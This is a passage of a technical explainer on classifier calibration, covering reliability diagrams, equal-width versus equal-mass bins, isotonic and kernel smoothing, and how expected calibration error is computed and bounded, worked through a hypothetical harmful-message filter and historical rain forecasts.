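# Calibration curves, expected calibration error and the L2 calibration distance

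## What it means for a classifier's probabilities to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities that a model or a person gives to events and how often those events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the match holds at every other probability the forecaster uses. A calibration curve plots observed frequency against predicted probability, and perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. The most common single-number summary of the curve is expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between predicted probability and observed frequency. The L2 calibration distance squares those distances before averaging them, which gives the large ones more weight.

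The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. According to Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, the first recognisably modern probability forecasts may be those that Cleve Hallenbeck described in 1920. The US Weather Bureau made chances of rain an official nationwide product in 1965. Hallenbeck checked forecasts against outcomes, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces his table of 123 forecasts. Of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, 8 were followed by rain, or 53%. Meteorologists called the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies "reliability", which is why many people still call the calibration curve a reliability diagram.

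### The definition

A classifier sorts cases into classes. A probabilistic classifier also returns a number between 0 and 1 for each class, called the predicted probability or score. For example, a filter might give each message on a website a probability of being harmful. With two classes, one number is enough, since the probability of "harmless" is 1 minus the probability of "harmful". Before anyone can check the scores, someone has to label each message 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.

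The filter is calibrated if 70% of the messages with a score of 0.7 are harmful, 20% of those with a score of 0.2, and so on for every score that it gives. Write X for a message drawn at random, f(X) for its score and Y for its label. The condition is then

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X)

The left side is the average label among messages that share a score. Every label is 0 or 1, so this average is the share of those messages that are harmful. Few messages have exactly the same score, so evaluators group nearby scores into ranges called bins. With more than two classes, the definition has several versions, some stricter than others.

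A single case can't show whether a filter is calibrated. If the filter gives a message a score of 0.7, the score is off by 0.3 if the message is harmful and by 0.7 if it is harmless. But if ten messages all have a score of 0.7 and seven are harmful, the filter is perfectly calibrated on those ten. Lane (2025) makes this point with similar numbers in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*.

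The equation constrains only the average over messages with the same score, which may have little else in common. Suppose the filter gives 0.5 to every message containing a threat, and half of these are real threats while the other half are lines quoted from films. The score is calibrated, yet a careful reader would give no message in the group a probability near 50%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) contrasts calibration with the best possible predictor, which gives each case its true probability given everything known about it. That predictor is calibrated, but so are many worse ones. Two calibrated forecasters can also give different chances of rain for tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%, without contradiction, because each is averaging over a different set of days.

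People can act on a calibrated probability at face value. Suppose that removing a harmless message is four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up. If a message has probability p of being harmful, removing it has an expected loss of 4(1 − p) and leaving it up has an expected loss of p, so removal is better when p exceeds 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues derive such thresholds directly from the losses. But if only half of the messages with a score of 0.85 are harmful, this threshold leads to their removal even though leaving them up has a lower expected loss.

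If the equation holds at every score, the mean score over all messages must equal the base rate, which is the share of all messages that are harmful. A mean equal to the base rate does not guarantee calibration, because scores that are too high in one range can be offset by scores that are too low in another.

### Accuracy, ranking and sharpness

Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy, ranking ability and sharpness. Accuracy is the share of correct answers after the scores are converted to yes or no, typically with a cutoff of 0.5. Ranking ability, which medical statisticians call discrimination, is the tendency of cases where the event occurs to get higher scores than cases where it does not. Its usual measure is the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines this as the share of pairs, each made up of one case with the event and one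 without, in which the case with the event has the higher score. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For a yes-or-no event, sharpness is how close the predictions are to 0 or 1.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) distinguishes these with an example in which it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones, another announces 50% every day, and a third announces 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones. A fourth forecaster gets the weather exactly backwards, announcing 0% on the rainy days and 100% on the dry ones.

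| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Accuracy | C-statistic (ties count half) | Sharpness | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 | greatest possible | yes |
| 50% | 50% | 50%, whichever answer 50% stands for | 0.5 | none | yes |
| 75% | 25% | 100% | 1 | moderate | no |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | greatest possible | no |

The third forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly but is still miscalibrated, because it rains on every "75%" day and on none of the "25%" days. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can easily correct this by reading 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, which gives the same forecasts as the first forecaster. Relabeling doesn't help with the forecaster who gives 50% every day, because the new number would be the same on rainy and dry days.

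The C-statistic depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Halving every score from a calibrated filter leaves the messages in the same order, so the C-statistic does not change, but every score above zero is now too low. *Calibration*, a paper on models that predict patients' risks, warns that a model may rank patients well and still give estimates that are too high for all of them, including those who go on to have the event. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that when two models have nearly identical ranking curves, one can be well calibrated and the other badly calibrated, and the second will mislead anyone making a decision that depends on the absolute risk.

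Unlike the rest, sharpness can be measured without the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe it as a property of the forecasts only, and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The fourth forecaster shows why the condition matters, because that forecaster's predictions are as sharp as possible every day and always wrong.

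### The forecaster who always gives the base rate

If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days given that forecast. But these forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, used this case to explain why calibration is not sufficient for forecasts to be good, although people often treat it as a minimum requirement. Similarly, a filter that ignores the text and gives every message the base rate of harm is calibrated but doesn't distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

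DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, places this forecaster at one end of a scale. Calibrated forecasters range from the "perfect" one, who gives only 0 or 1 and is always right, to the "useless" one, who repeats the probability that the listener already held. DeGroot compares those in between by what he calls refinement. Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts could produce forecasts with the same statistical behaviour as B's. Anyone choosing between them would then choose A, whatever decision the forecast was for. Some pairs of calibrated forecasters can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

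The Brier score distinguishes between calibrated forecasters because it rewards both calibration and the sorting of cases. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score, the best known of its kind, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) scored ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained 3 times out of 10, and they got 0.19. Brier wrote that a forecaster with no skill should forecast 0.3 every time, which would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so these figures are double those of the modern yes-or-no version.) In the alternating weather above, the modern version gives 0 to the perfect forecaster and 0.25 to the one who always announces 50%, though both are calibrated. Foster and Hart conclude that tests of expertise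 should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. Another of their reasons is a 1998 theorem by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, which shows that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather.

On a finite sample, a forecaster that always predicts the base rate can score better than one that reports the true probability of every case. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that replacing all of a predictor's probabilities with their average does not worsen its score on any established calibration measure, and often improves it. With ECE, this happens because a single prediction is compared only with the overall frequency, where chance deviations in opposite directions cancel. Reporting the true probabilities leads to many comparisons, each on fewer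 cases, and chance leaves some error in most of them. A lower measured error therefore does not always mean better probabilities. If a hospital judged a doctor on calibration alone, the doctor would have a reason to give every patient the same probability. Hartline and colleagues built a new measure to remove that incentive.

### Overconfident, or too high?

Most descriptions of miscalibration use the words "overconfident" and "underconfident". A classifier is overconfident when its scores are more extreme than the outcomes justify, and underconfident when they are less extreme. The forecaster who announced 75% and 25% was underconfident. These words suit a model that picks an answer and gives a confidence, its estimated probability that the answer is right. Such a model is overconfident when it is right less often than its confidence implies.

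For a yes-or-no event, a score below 0.5 can be too low and still be overconfident. Suppose a filter gives each message in a batch a score of 0.1, and 30% of the messages are harmful. The score is too low, since it should have been 0.3. But a score of 0.1 amounts to answering "harmless" with a confidence of 0.9, and that answer is right only 70% of the time, so the filter is also overconfident. If the score is 0.3 and 10% of the messages are harmful, the score is too high and the filter is underconfident in its answer "harmless". Above 0.5, a score that is too high is overconfident, at least when the observed frequency is also above 0.5.

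Writers use "over-confident" in different senses and don't always say which they mean. Lane calls a classifier over-confident "in the target class" when its scores exceed the observed frequency. This means that the scores are too high, and such a classifier can still be underconfident in the answer it chooses. Medical statistics measures the two problems separately. *Natural language processing in low back pain and spine diseases* explains that a calibration intercept measures whether predictions are too high or too low overall, while a calibration slope measures their spread, with a slope below 1 meaning that they are too extreme.

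For a yes-or-no event, "too high" and "too low" are the safer terms. The gap at a given score is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency, so a positive gap means the prediction was too high. Some texts, including the University of Washington course note *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, reverse the subtraction, so a positive error means the prediction was too low.

### Two meanings of "skewed"

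People who call a classifier's probabilities skewed may mean that they are crowded, with most of them falling in one part of the scale. For example, a filter for harmful messages will give most messages scores near 0 on a website where nearly all of them are harmless, and those scores may be appropriate. Crowding depends only on the scores, so you can see it in a histogram without any labels.

They may instead mean that the error is one-sided, with scores too high or too low over most of the scale. Detecting this requires comparing the scores with the labels.

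Crowded predictions and calibration error can each occur without the other. The base-rate forecaster's predictions all sit at one point, yet they have no calibration error. A filter can spread its scores evenly over the scale and still set nearly all of them 0.1 too high.

Crowding and one-sided error also affect ECE differently. Crowding adds nothing to ECE by itself, but because ECE weights each part of the scale by the number of cases in it, crowding determines which part of the curve ECE mostly measures. A large gap where few predictions fall may barely change ECE. With one-sided error, no gaps have opposite signs, so if no score is too low, ECE equals the mean score minus the base rate. A filter whose every score is 0.1 too high has an ECE of 0.1, as does one whose every score is 0.1 too low, because ECE averages absolute gaps.

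## How a calibration curve is drawn and read

A filter for harmful messages can easily have both crowded scores and one-sided error. Suppose one has scored 10,000 messages, and people have since labeled them all. They found 330 harmful ones, a base rate of 3.3%. To draw the filter's calibration curve:

1. Sort the messages by score.
2. Cut the scale from 0 to 1 into bins. Here there are five, each 0.2 wide.
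3. In each bin, compute the mean score and the observed frequency, which is the share of messages there that are harmful.
4. Plot one point per bin, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis, and join the points.
5. Draw the diagonal for comparison, give each point an error bar, and put a histogram of the scores underneath.

| Scores | Messages | Mean prediction | Harmful messages | Observed frequency | Gap | Standard error |
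|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 9,000 | 0.02 | 135 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 500 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 250 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 150 | 0.75 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.050 |

The curve starts almost on the diagonal at the left end and lies far below it everywhere else. It rises all the way, so messages with higher scores are harmful more often, but the scores are much too high. Of the 100 messages that the filter rates about 95% likely to be harmful, only half are harmful.

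The same steps work for a model that picks one answer out of many. The score is then the model's confidence in its answer, and the event is that the answer is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) drew their diagrams this way in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, plotting accuracy in each bin against mean confidence.

### Why the point belongs at the mean prediction

Some diagrams put each point at the middle of its bin. *From Uncertainty to Precision* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues, 2024) still describes the standard curve this way. This misstates the gap when scores are unevenly spread inside a bin, as they usually are when they are crowded together. The middle of the lowest bin in the table is 0.1, but the mean score there is 0.02. A point drawn at 0.1 would show a gap of 0.085, which is 17 times the true gap. In the highest bin, a point drawn at 0.9 would shrink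 the gap from 0.45 to 0.40.

Drawing a point at its bin's midpoint can displace it by as much as half the bin's width, which can hide a calibration error or create the appearance of one. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with two bins. The event occurs in one of the four cases with a score of 0 and in three of the four with a score of 1. Every score is 0.25 away from the observed frequency, yet points drawn at the bins' midpoints, 0.25 and 0.75, land exactly on the diagonal.

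A bar chart can hide calibration error because each bar shows a bin's observed frequency but not its mean prediction. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, describe a bin from 0 to 0.1 with an observed frequency of 0.08 and a mean prediction of 0.02. A perfectly calibrated model with a mean prediction of 0.08 would have an identical bar. They suggest tilting the top of each bar to 45 degrees, parallel to the diagonal. The vertical distance between the bar's top and the diagonal then equals the gap between observed frequency and mean prediction.

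### Could the gaps be noise?

An observed frequency y computed from n messages has a standard error of √(y(1 − y)/n), which is roughly how far chance typically moves it from one sample to the next. In the last bin, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, so the gap of 0.45 is nine standard errors. The gaps in the three middle bins are 11 or 12 standard errors each, so noise doesn't explain this curve. Even the gap of 0.005 at the left end is about four standard errors, so it is probably real too, though too small to matter to most people.

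The formula is unreliable when a bin has very few forecasts. Hallenbeck's rain table from 1920 has one forecast between 80% and 89% and one above 90%, and rain followed both. The observed frequency in each bin is therefore 1, and the formula gives a standard error of 0. A Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution, works better here. For one success in one trial, the 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 1, so each point carries almost no information.

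Simple error bars also treat the number of cases in each bin and their mean score as fixed, though both would change in a new sample. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) proposes consistency bars, which show how far the observed frequencies would stray from the diagonal if the forecasts were reliable. A computer draws a new set of scores from the old ones, with replacement, and simulates an outcome for each, so that a message with a score of 0.95 comes out harmful 95% of the time. It then recomputes the curve. Repeating this many times gives a range for each bin. If the filter were calibrated, about 95 of the 100 messages in the last bin would be harmful, give or take about 2, but only 50 are.

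Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, distinguish consistency bands from confidence bands. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where a calibrated forecaster's curve could fall by chance. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows where the true curve may lie. The two look alike, so it's worth checking which one a diagram uses. Dimitriadis and colleagues also warn that their methods assume independent cases, or at least interchangeable ones. If 40 of the 100 top-scoring messages were copies of one post, the real uncertainty would be much larger than the formula's 0.05.

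### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

The table uses equal-width bins, which each cover the same stretch of the scale. The alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of cases and can have very different widths. According to Kängsepp and colleagues, people usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, but there is no consensus on how many to use or where to put them.

Equal-width bins can be nearly empty, which is the argument for equal-mass bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models answering 1,000 test questions, chose equal-mass bins for this reason. It points out that on questions with four options, a good model rarely has a confidence below 0.25, so equal-width bins in that range are empty or unreliable. It set the number of bins by Sturges' rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of cases, adds 1 and rounds up, giving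 11 bins for 1,000 questions. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also advises roughly equal numbers of cases per bin and no empty bins, but notes that this isn't always possible.

When most scores are close together, equal-mass bins can hide the worst part of a calibration curve. With five bins, equal-mass binning sorts the filter's 10,000 messages by score and puts 2,000 in each. For simplicity, this example treats all 9,000 low scores as 0.02 and spreads their 135 harmful messages evenly among them. Four of the bins then contain only low scores, with a mean prediction of 0.02 and an observed frequency of 0.015. The fifth mixes the remaining 1,000 low scores with all 1,000 scores above 0.2, so its mean prediction is 0.239 and its observed frequency is 210/2,000 = 0.105.

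The largest visible gap has fallen from 0.45 to 0.134, and the filter is exactly the same. Four of the five points sit on top of each other at the left end, and there is nothing at all to the right of 0.239, where the filter is at its worst. More bins would help. Sturges' rule would give 15, and the largest gap would then be about 0.32 if every message had the mean score of its original bin. It would take 100 equal-mass bins to give the top hundred messages a point of their own and bring back the gap of 0.45, and 90 of those points would coincide. (More bins also mean fewer cases in each, which biases estimates of calibration error.)

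Tied scores are another problem for equal-mass bins. If 9,000 messages all score exactly 0.02, nothing determines which 1,000 of them go into the fifth bin. The gap in that bin would be 0.141 if none of those 1,000 were harmful, and 0.074 if they included all 135 harmful messages among the 9,000. Dimitriadis and colleagues name ties at bin edges as the typical reason why equal-mass diagrams are unstable.

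Ties are common when language models state their confidence as a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used only 15 to 28 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. Ties affect equal-width bins too. One of the models, LLaMA-4-Maverick, answered "90" in 36% of cases. With ten equal-width bins, 0.9 is the boundary between two of them, so all of these answers fall in either the lower or the upper bin, depending on which one the programmer chose to include the boundary.

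Equal-width diagrams can also change a lot when the number of bins changes slightly. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different curves. The set covered 92 days, so some bins held very few forecasts. Bins that are too wide can hide miscalibration. Silva Filho and colleagues redrew Hallenbeck's 123 forecasts with only two bins and judged that this lost too much information. The 86 forecasts below 50% then share a bin, and their mean is about 28% if each is placed in the middle of its original range. Rain followed 29% of them, which looks close to perfect, but it followed 53% of the forecasts between 40% and 49%.

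Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, describe an unavoidable trade-off between averaging away noise with wide bins and preserving detail with narrow ones. They add that being free to choose the bins lets an analyst fudge the result, deliberately or not. For the filter, equal-width bins are the better choice for anyone who plans to act on high scores. The high-score bins hold few predictions, but the error bars show that they hold enough.

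### Curves without fixed bins

Some pooling of cases is unavoidable. If every score is different and nothing is pooled, each group contains one message, so its observed frequency is 0 or 1, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes. Methods without fixed bins use the data or a smoothing rule to determine which cases to pool, and each assumes something about the true curve.

**Isotonic regression** assumes that the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. It starts with each distinct score as its own group. Wherever the frequency drops from one group to the next, it merges the two and gives them their joint frequency, repeating this until no drops remain. For four messages in order of score with labels 0, 1, 0, 1, the middle two merge and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1. The flat stretches of the curve act as bins, so nobody has to choose the bins. Dimitriadis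 and colleagues build their diagrams this way. In one of their Niamey examples, the rain forecasts came from a 52-member ensemble, a set of parallel runs of a weather model. Forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (17% to 38%) formed one group, with rain on 12.5% of days. Those from 21/52 to 42/52 (40% to 81%) formed another, with rain on 48.1%.

The assumption is usually reasonable, but it can hide a real failure. Suppose only 20 of the filter's top 100 messages were harmful, perhaps because the filter gives its highest scores to news reports about violence. The observed frequency would drop from 0.30 to 0.20 between the last two bins. Isotonic regression would merge the two bins and draw a flat line at 0.26. In bins this small, the drop might be due to chance, which is the argument for smoothing it away. But the method would also remove the drop if each bin held thousands of messages, when chance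 would be an unlikely explanation.

**Kernel smoothing** assumes that the true curve changes little over short distances. The estimate at a score t is a weighted average of all the labels, in which nearby scores count most:

μ̂(t) = Σ K(t, pᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(t, pᵢ)

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are the score and label of message i, and K is typically a bell curve. The user chooses its width, called the bandwidth. A version by Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran reflects the bell curve at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside that range. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) used it with a bandwidth of 0.1 and got a curve that mostly agreed with the binned one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, used 0.05.

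The difference between those two bandwidths would matter a lot for the filter. If we give each message the mean score of its bin, we can estimate the curve at a score of 0.25, where the observed frequency is 0.10. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the 9,000 messages at 0.02 each get a small weight, but together they lower the estimate to about 0.05. With a bandwidth of 0.05, their influence is negligible and the estimate is 0.10.

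**Local regression** averages over a fixed share of the cases, those with the nearest scores, however far away they are. Fernandes Machado and colleagues recommend it because it gives smoother curves than bins do. Where scores are sparse, though, the nearest cases can be too far away to give a good estimate. If the share is a tenth, the 1,000 messages nearest to 0.95 are all those with scores above 0.2. Of these, 195 are harmful, so if all 1,000 counted equally, the curve at 0.95 would be at 0.195 instead of 0.50. Fernandes Machado and colleagues also warn that the method will draw a curve even where there are no scores, and they cut theirs off at the lowest and highest scores observed. Medical researchers often fit smooth curves too. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) describes versions based on logistic regression, local regression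 and splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces.

A binned diagram also relies on assumptions. Kängsepp and colleagues proved that measuring gaps with bins is equivalent to fitting a curve that runs parallel to the diagonal inside each bin, as if every score in the bin were wrong by the same amount. They also compared methods on data whose true curve they could estimate very precisely. Isotonic regression and two other fitted curves typically came closer to the true curve than the binned diagrams did.

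Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer a plot that needs neither bins nor a bandwidth, so nobody can fudge it by choosing them. They sort the cases by score and plot a running total of label minus score, divided by the number of cases. A calibrated model gives a roughly flat line, and a slope means miscalibration. For the filter, the line falls by 0.0045 over the first 9,000 messages and by 0.026 over the last 1,000. The plot works less well when scores are crowded, because the top 100 messages take up only 1% of its width if every message gets equal space.

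### Reading the shape

A curve below the diagonal means the scores are too high, and a curve above it means they are too low. In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots*, the curve for an ovarian cancer model lies above the diagonal, so the model appears to underestimate patients' risks.

Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reading a point's horizontal distance to the diagonal rather than the more natural vertical one, because we can change the scores but not the frequencies. The filter's last point, at a score of 0.95 and a frequency of 0.50, is too far to the right. Changing the score to 0.50 would move it onto the diagonal.

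When the curve crosses the diagonal, the direction matters:

- If it starts above the diagonal and ends below it, low scores are too low and high scores are too high. The scores are too extreme, which is the usual picture of overconfidence.
- If it starts below and ends above, the scores are too close to the middle, which is the usual picture of underconfidence.

The UK Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* includes an example curve that is flatter than the diagonal, like the overconfident one. When the forecast probability of an unusually warm season is 65%, the actual frequency is closer to 55%.

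When a curve lies entirely on one side of the diagonal, it is still safer to call the predictions "too high" or "too low" than overconfident or underconfident. The filter, for example, is underconfident in the answer "harmless" at 0.25 and overconfident in "harmful" at 0.95. In a diagram of confidence against accuracy, though, a curve below the diagonal always means overconfidence. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in a 110-layer image classifier. The curve for an older 5-layer network stayed close to the diagonal, although the network was less accurate.

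A flat curve means the event is equally common at every score, so the scores don't separate the cases. A forecaster that always predicts the base rate produces a single point on the diagonal. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) gives a real example of a model of cockroach infestations that is calibrated, but its predictions don't show where roaches are more likely.

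A calibration curve can end well short of 1 if a system rarely forecasts high probabilities. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI system StormScope with a US government model. For the most intense storms, both curves end below a forecast probability of 0.4, because most members of either system's ensemble rarely predict such a storm at the same time. The diagram therefore gives no evidence of how reliable a 70% forecast from either system would be. The probabilities that both systems did give were too high.

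### What a curve conceals without its histogram

A point on a calibration curve looks the same whether it is based on 9,000 messages or 100. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram therefore doesn't show how many cases are well calibrated, and their opening figure has a histogram of confidence above each diagram. Cases are often spread very unevenly across the bins. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) found that most of the confidences of accurate image classifiers fell into one or two of the 15 bins it used.

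The curve doesn't show how many messages each bin holds. If each bin held 2,000, the filter's five points would stay the same, but the base rate would be 22% instead of 3.3%, and the ECE, which is the average gap per message, would be about 0.27 instead of 0.03.

There are several ways to add the missing information. The Met Office prints a separate "sharpness diagram" of how often each probability was forecast. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* varies the width of the curve with the number of cases and draws separate histograms for right and wrong answers. When scores are very crowded, an ordinary histogram can make the smallest bars hard to see. The filter's tallest bar would be 90 times the height of its shortest, so on a chart 9 centimeters high, the messages with the largest gaps would get a bar of 1 millimeter. A logarithmic scale keeps that bar visible. Another option is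 to print the number of messages beside each point.

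## How expected calibration error is computed

To compute ECE, multiply the absolute gap in each bin by the share of the cases in that bin, and add up the results:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |gap_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the number of cases overall. The filter's five bins hold 90%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.5% and 1% of the 10,000 messages, so its ECE is

0.90 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.025 × 0.30 + 0.015 × 0.45 + 0.01 × 0.45
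= 0.0045 + 0.0075 + 0.0075 + 0.00675 + 0.0045 ≈ 0.031

Many papers would write this as 3.1%. The first and last terms are equal because the last bin's gap is 90 times as large as the first's, but the first bin has 90 times as many messages.

### What the number means

ECE is the average size of the bin gap across all messages in the test set, with each message assigned the gap of its bin. For the filter, 90% of messages are in bins with a gap of 0.005, and the other 10% are in bins with a gap of 0.15 or more. The filter's ECE is 0.031, although no bin has a gap close to that size.

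The average distance between a message's score and its label can be large even for a calibrated filter, so it differs from ECE. If every message had the mean score of its bin, the filter's average distance would be about 0.07, more than twice its ECE.

The area between the calibration curve and the diagonal matches ECE only if the scores are spread evenly over the scale, although people often describe ECE as that area. The area gives equal weight to every part of the scale, however few cases fall there. For the filter, it is about 0.26, more than eight times the ECE. Guo and colleagues write the quantity behind ECE as an integral over the distribution of confidence, which is equivalent to redrawing the horizontal axis so that every case takes up the same width. The filter's lowest bin would then fill 90% of the axis and its highest bin 1%, and the area would be 0.031, the same as the ECE.

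*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also defines an unweighted "calibration error", the sum of the absolute gaps, which is 1.355 for the filter. In that sum, a bin with one message counts as much as a bin with 9,000, even though a single harmless message with a score of 0.95 is enough to produce a gap of 0.95. The textbook prefers ECE, which weights bins by size, because it is more stable and less prone to outliers.

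### The population quantity and its estimate

The figure of 0.031 describes 10,000 messages that people have already labeled. Usually we want to know about the messages that the filter will score next. The quantity of interest is then

E|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|

The expression inside the absolute value bars is, up to sign, the gap at a single score. The outer expectation averages the size of that gap over all the messages the filter might receive. This definition does not use bins.

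Authors use the name ECE for both the population quantity and its binned estimate. The University of Washington course note uses it for the population quantity. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls that quantity the "true calibration error" and keeps "ECE" for the binned estimate. Some authors read the E as "estimated", because a number computed from a finite test set only estimates the expectation.

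The estimate can be too low or too high, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) points out. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains that grouping cases into bins biases the estimate downward, while having few cases per bin biases it upward.

When scores can take any value, no method can guarantee a good estimate of ECE without assuming something about the curve. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes this for the squared version of ECE. Suppose all of a model's scores are very close to 0.5 but no two are the same. Each case might be a fair coin toss, which would make the model almost perfectly calibrated. Or each exact score might have a fixed outcome, with 0s and 1s scattered along the scale in no recognizable pattern. The gap would then be about 0.5 at every score, and so would the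 population ECE. A test set in which no score repeats would look the same either way. Binning in effect assumes the second possibility is false, because it treats nearby scores as having similar frequencies.

The problem disappears if a model uses only a few distinct scores. Each score can then have its own bin, and the estimate approaches the population quantity as the number of cases grows.

### Average bias sets a floor

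ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the mean prediction and the base rate. The mean prediction is the average of the bins' mean predictions, weighted by cases, and the base rate is the average of their observed frequencies with the same weights. Subtracting one from the other gives the weighted average of the gaps, with their signs:

mean prediction − base rate = Σ (n_b / n) × gap_b

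The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|mean prediction − base rate| ≤ Σ (n_b / n) × |gap_b| = ECE

The two sides are equal when no two gaps have opposite signs. The same proof works for the population quantity, with expectations in place of sums.

The filter's scores add up to 637.5, so it effectively predicts 637.5 harmful messages, while people found 330. Its mean prediction is 0.06375 and the base rate is 0.033. The difference, 0.03075, equals the ECE before rounding because all five gaps are positive.

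The floor is the same for any choice of bins, and a single bin covering the whole scale gives an ECE equal to it. In the previous section, switching to five equal-mass bins shrank the filter's largest visible gap from 0.45 to 0.134, but the ECE with those bins is still 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.134 ≈ 0.031.

Skewed predictions make ECE misleading only in some cases. If "skewed" means that the errors all go in the same direction and are large for most cases, ECE will reflect them. For example, if no score is too low and at least half are too high by 0.2 or more, ECE is at least 0.1, however crowded the scores are and wherever the bins lie. One-sided errors can have little effect on ECE only if they are small or, like the filter's, large for only a few cases.

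When events are rare, an error can be small in absolute terms and still be serious. A filter that gave every message a score of 0 would have an ECE of 0.033, which is the base rate and the most that scores can be too low on average. It would never detect a harmful message, yet its ECE would be almost the same as the real filter's.

The mean prediction and the base rate are useful to report alongside ECE. Neither requires bins, and their difference shows whether predictions are too high or too low on average, which ECE does not show.

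*V-ECE* (2026) extends this to curves that cross the diagonal. The absolute gap is the gap multiplied by +1 where scores are too high and by −1 where they are too low. You can therefore estimate ECE by multiplying each case's score minus label by the sign at that score, then averaging over all cases. You need to know which side of the diagonal the curve is on at each score, but not how far away it is. A wrong sign causes little error where the curve is close to the diagonal, because the error is proportional to the gap there. The filter is the simplest case, with a sign of +1 everywhere.

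### How ECE became standard

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced ECE and a measure of the largest gap in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, to test methods for correcting a classifier's scores after training. The usual citation is their conference paper from the following year, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). They used ten bins, and all their problems were yes-or-no, like the filter's. In one of their simulations, a classifier ranked the test cases almost perfectly, with a C-statistic of 1.00, but had an ECE of 0.14. Their correction method, which averages over many ways of binning the scores, reduced the ECE to 0.00 without affecting the ranking.

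Guo and colleagues made ECE the standard measure for neural networks in 2017. They used 15 equal-width bins and tested networks that choose among up to 1,000 classes. As in their diagrams, they scored only the network's confidence in its first choice. This is called top-label calibration. It ignores the probabilities of all the other classes, which must be assessed with separate metrics.

Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through a small example in which a model sorts nine cases into cats, dogs and toads. With five equal-width bins, two of which are empty, the numbers are:

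| Confidence | Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | −0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.20 |

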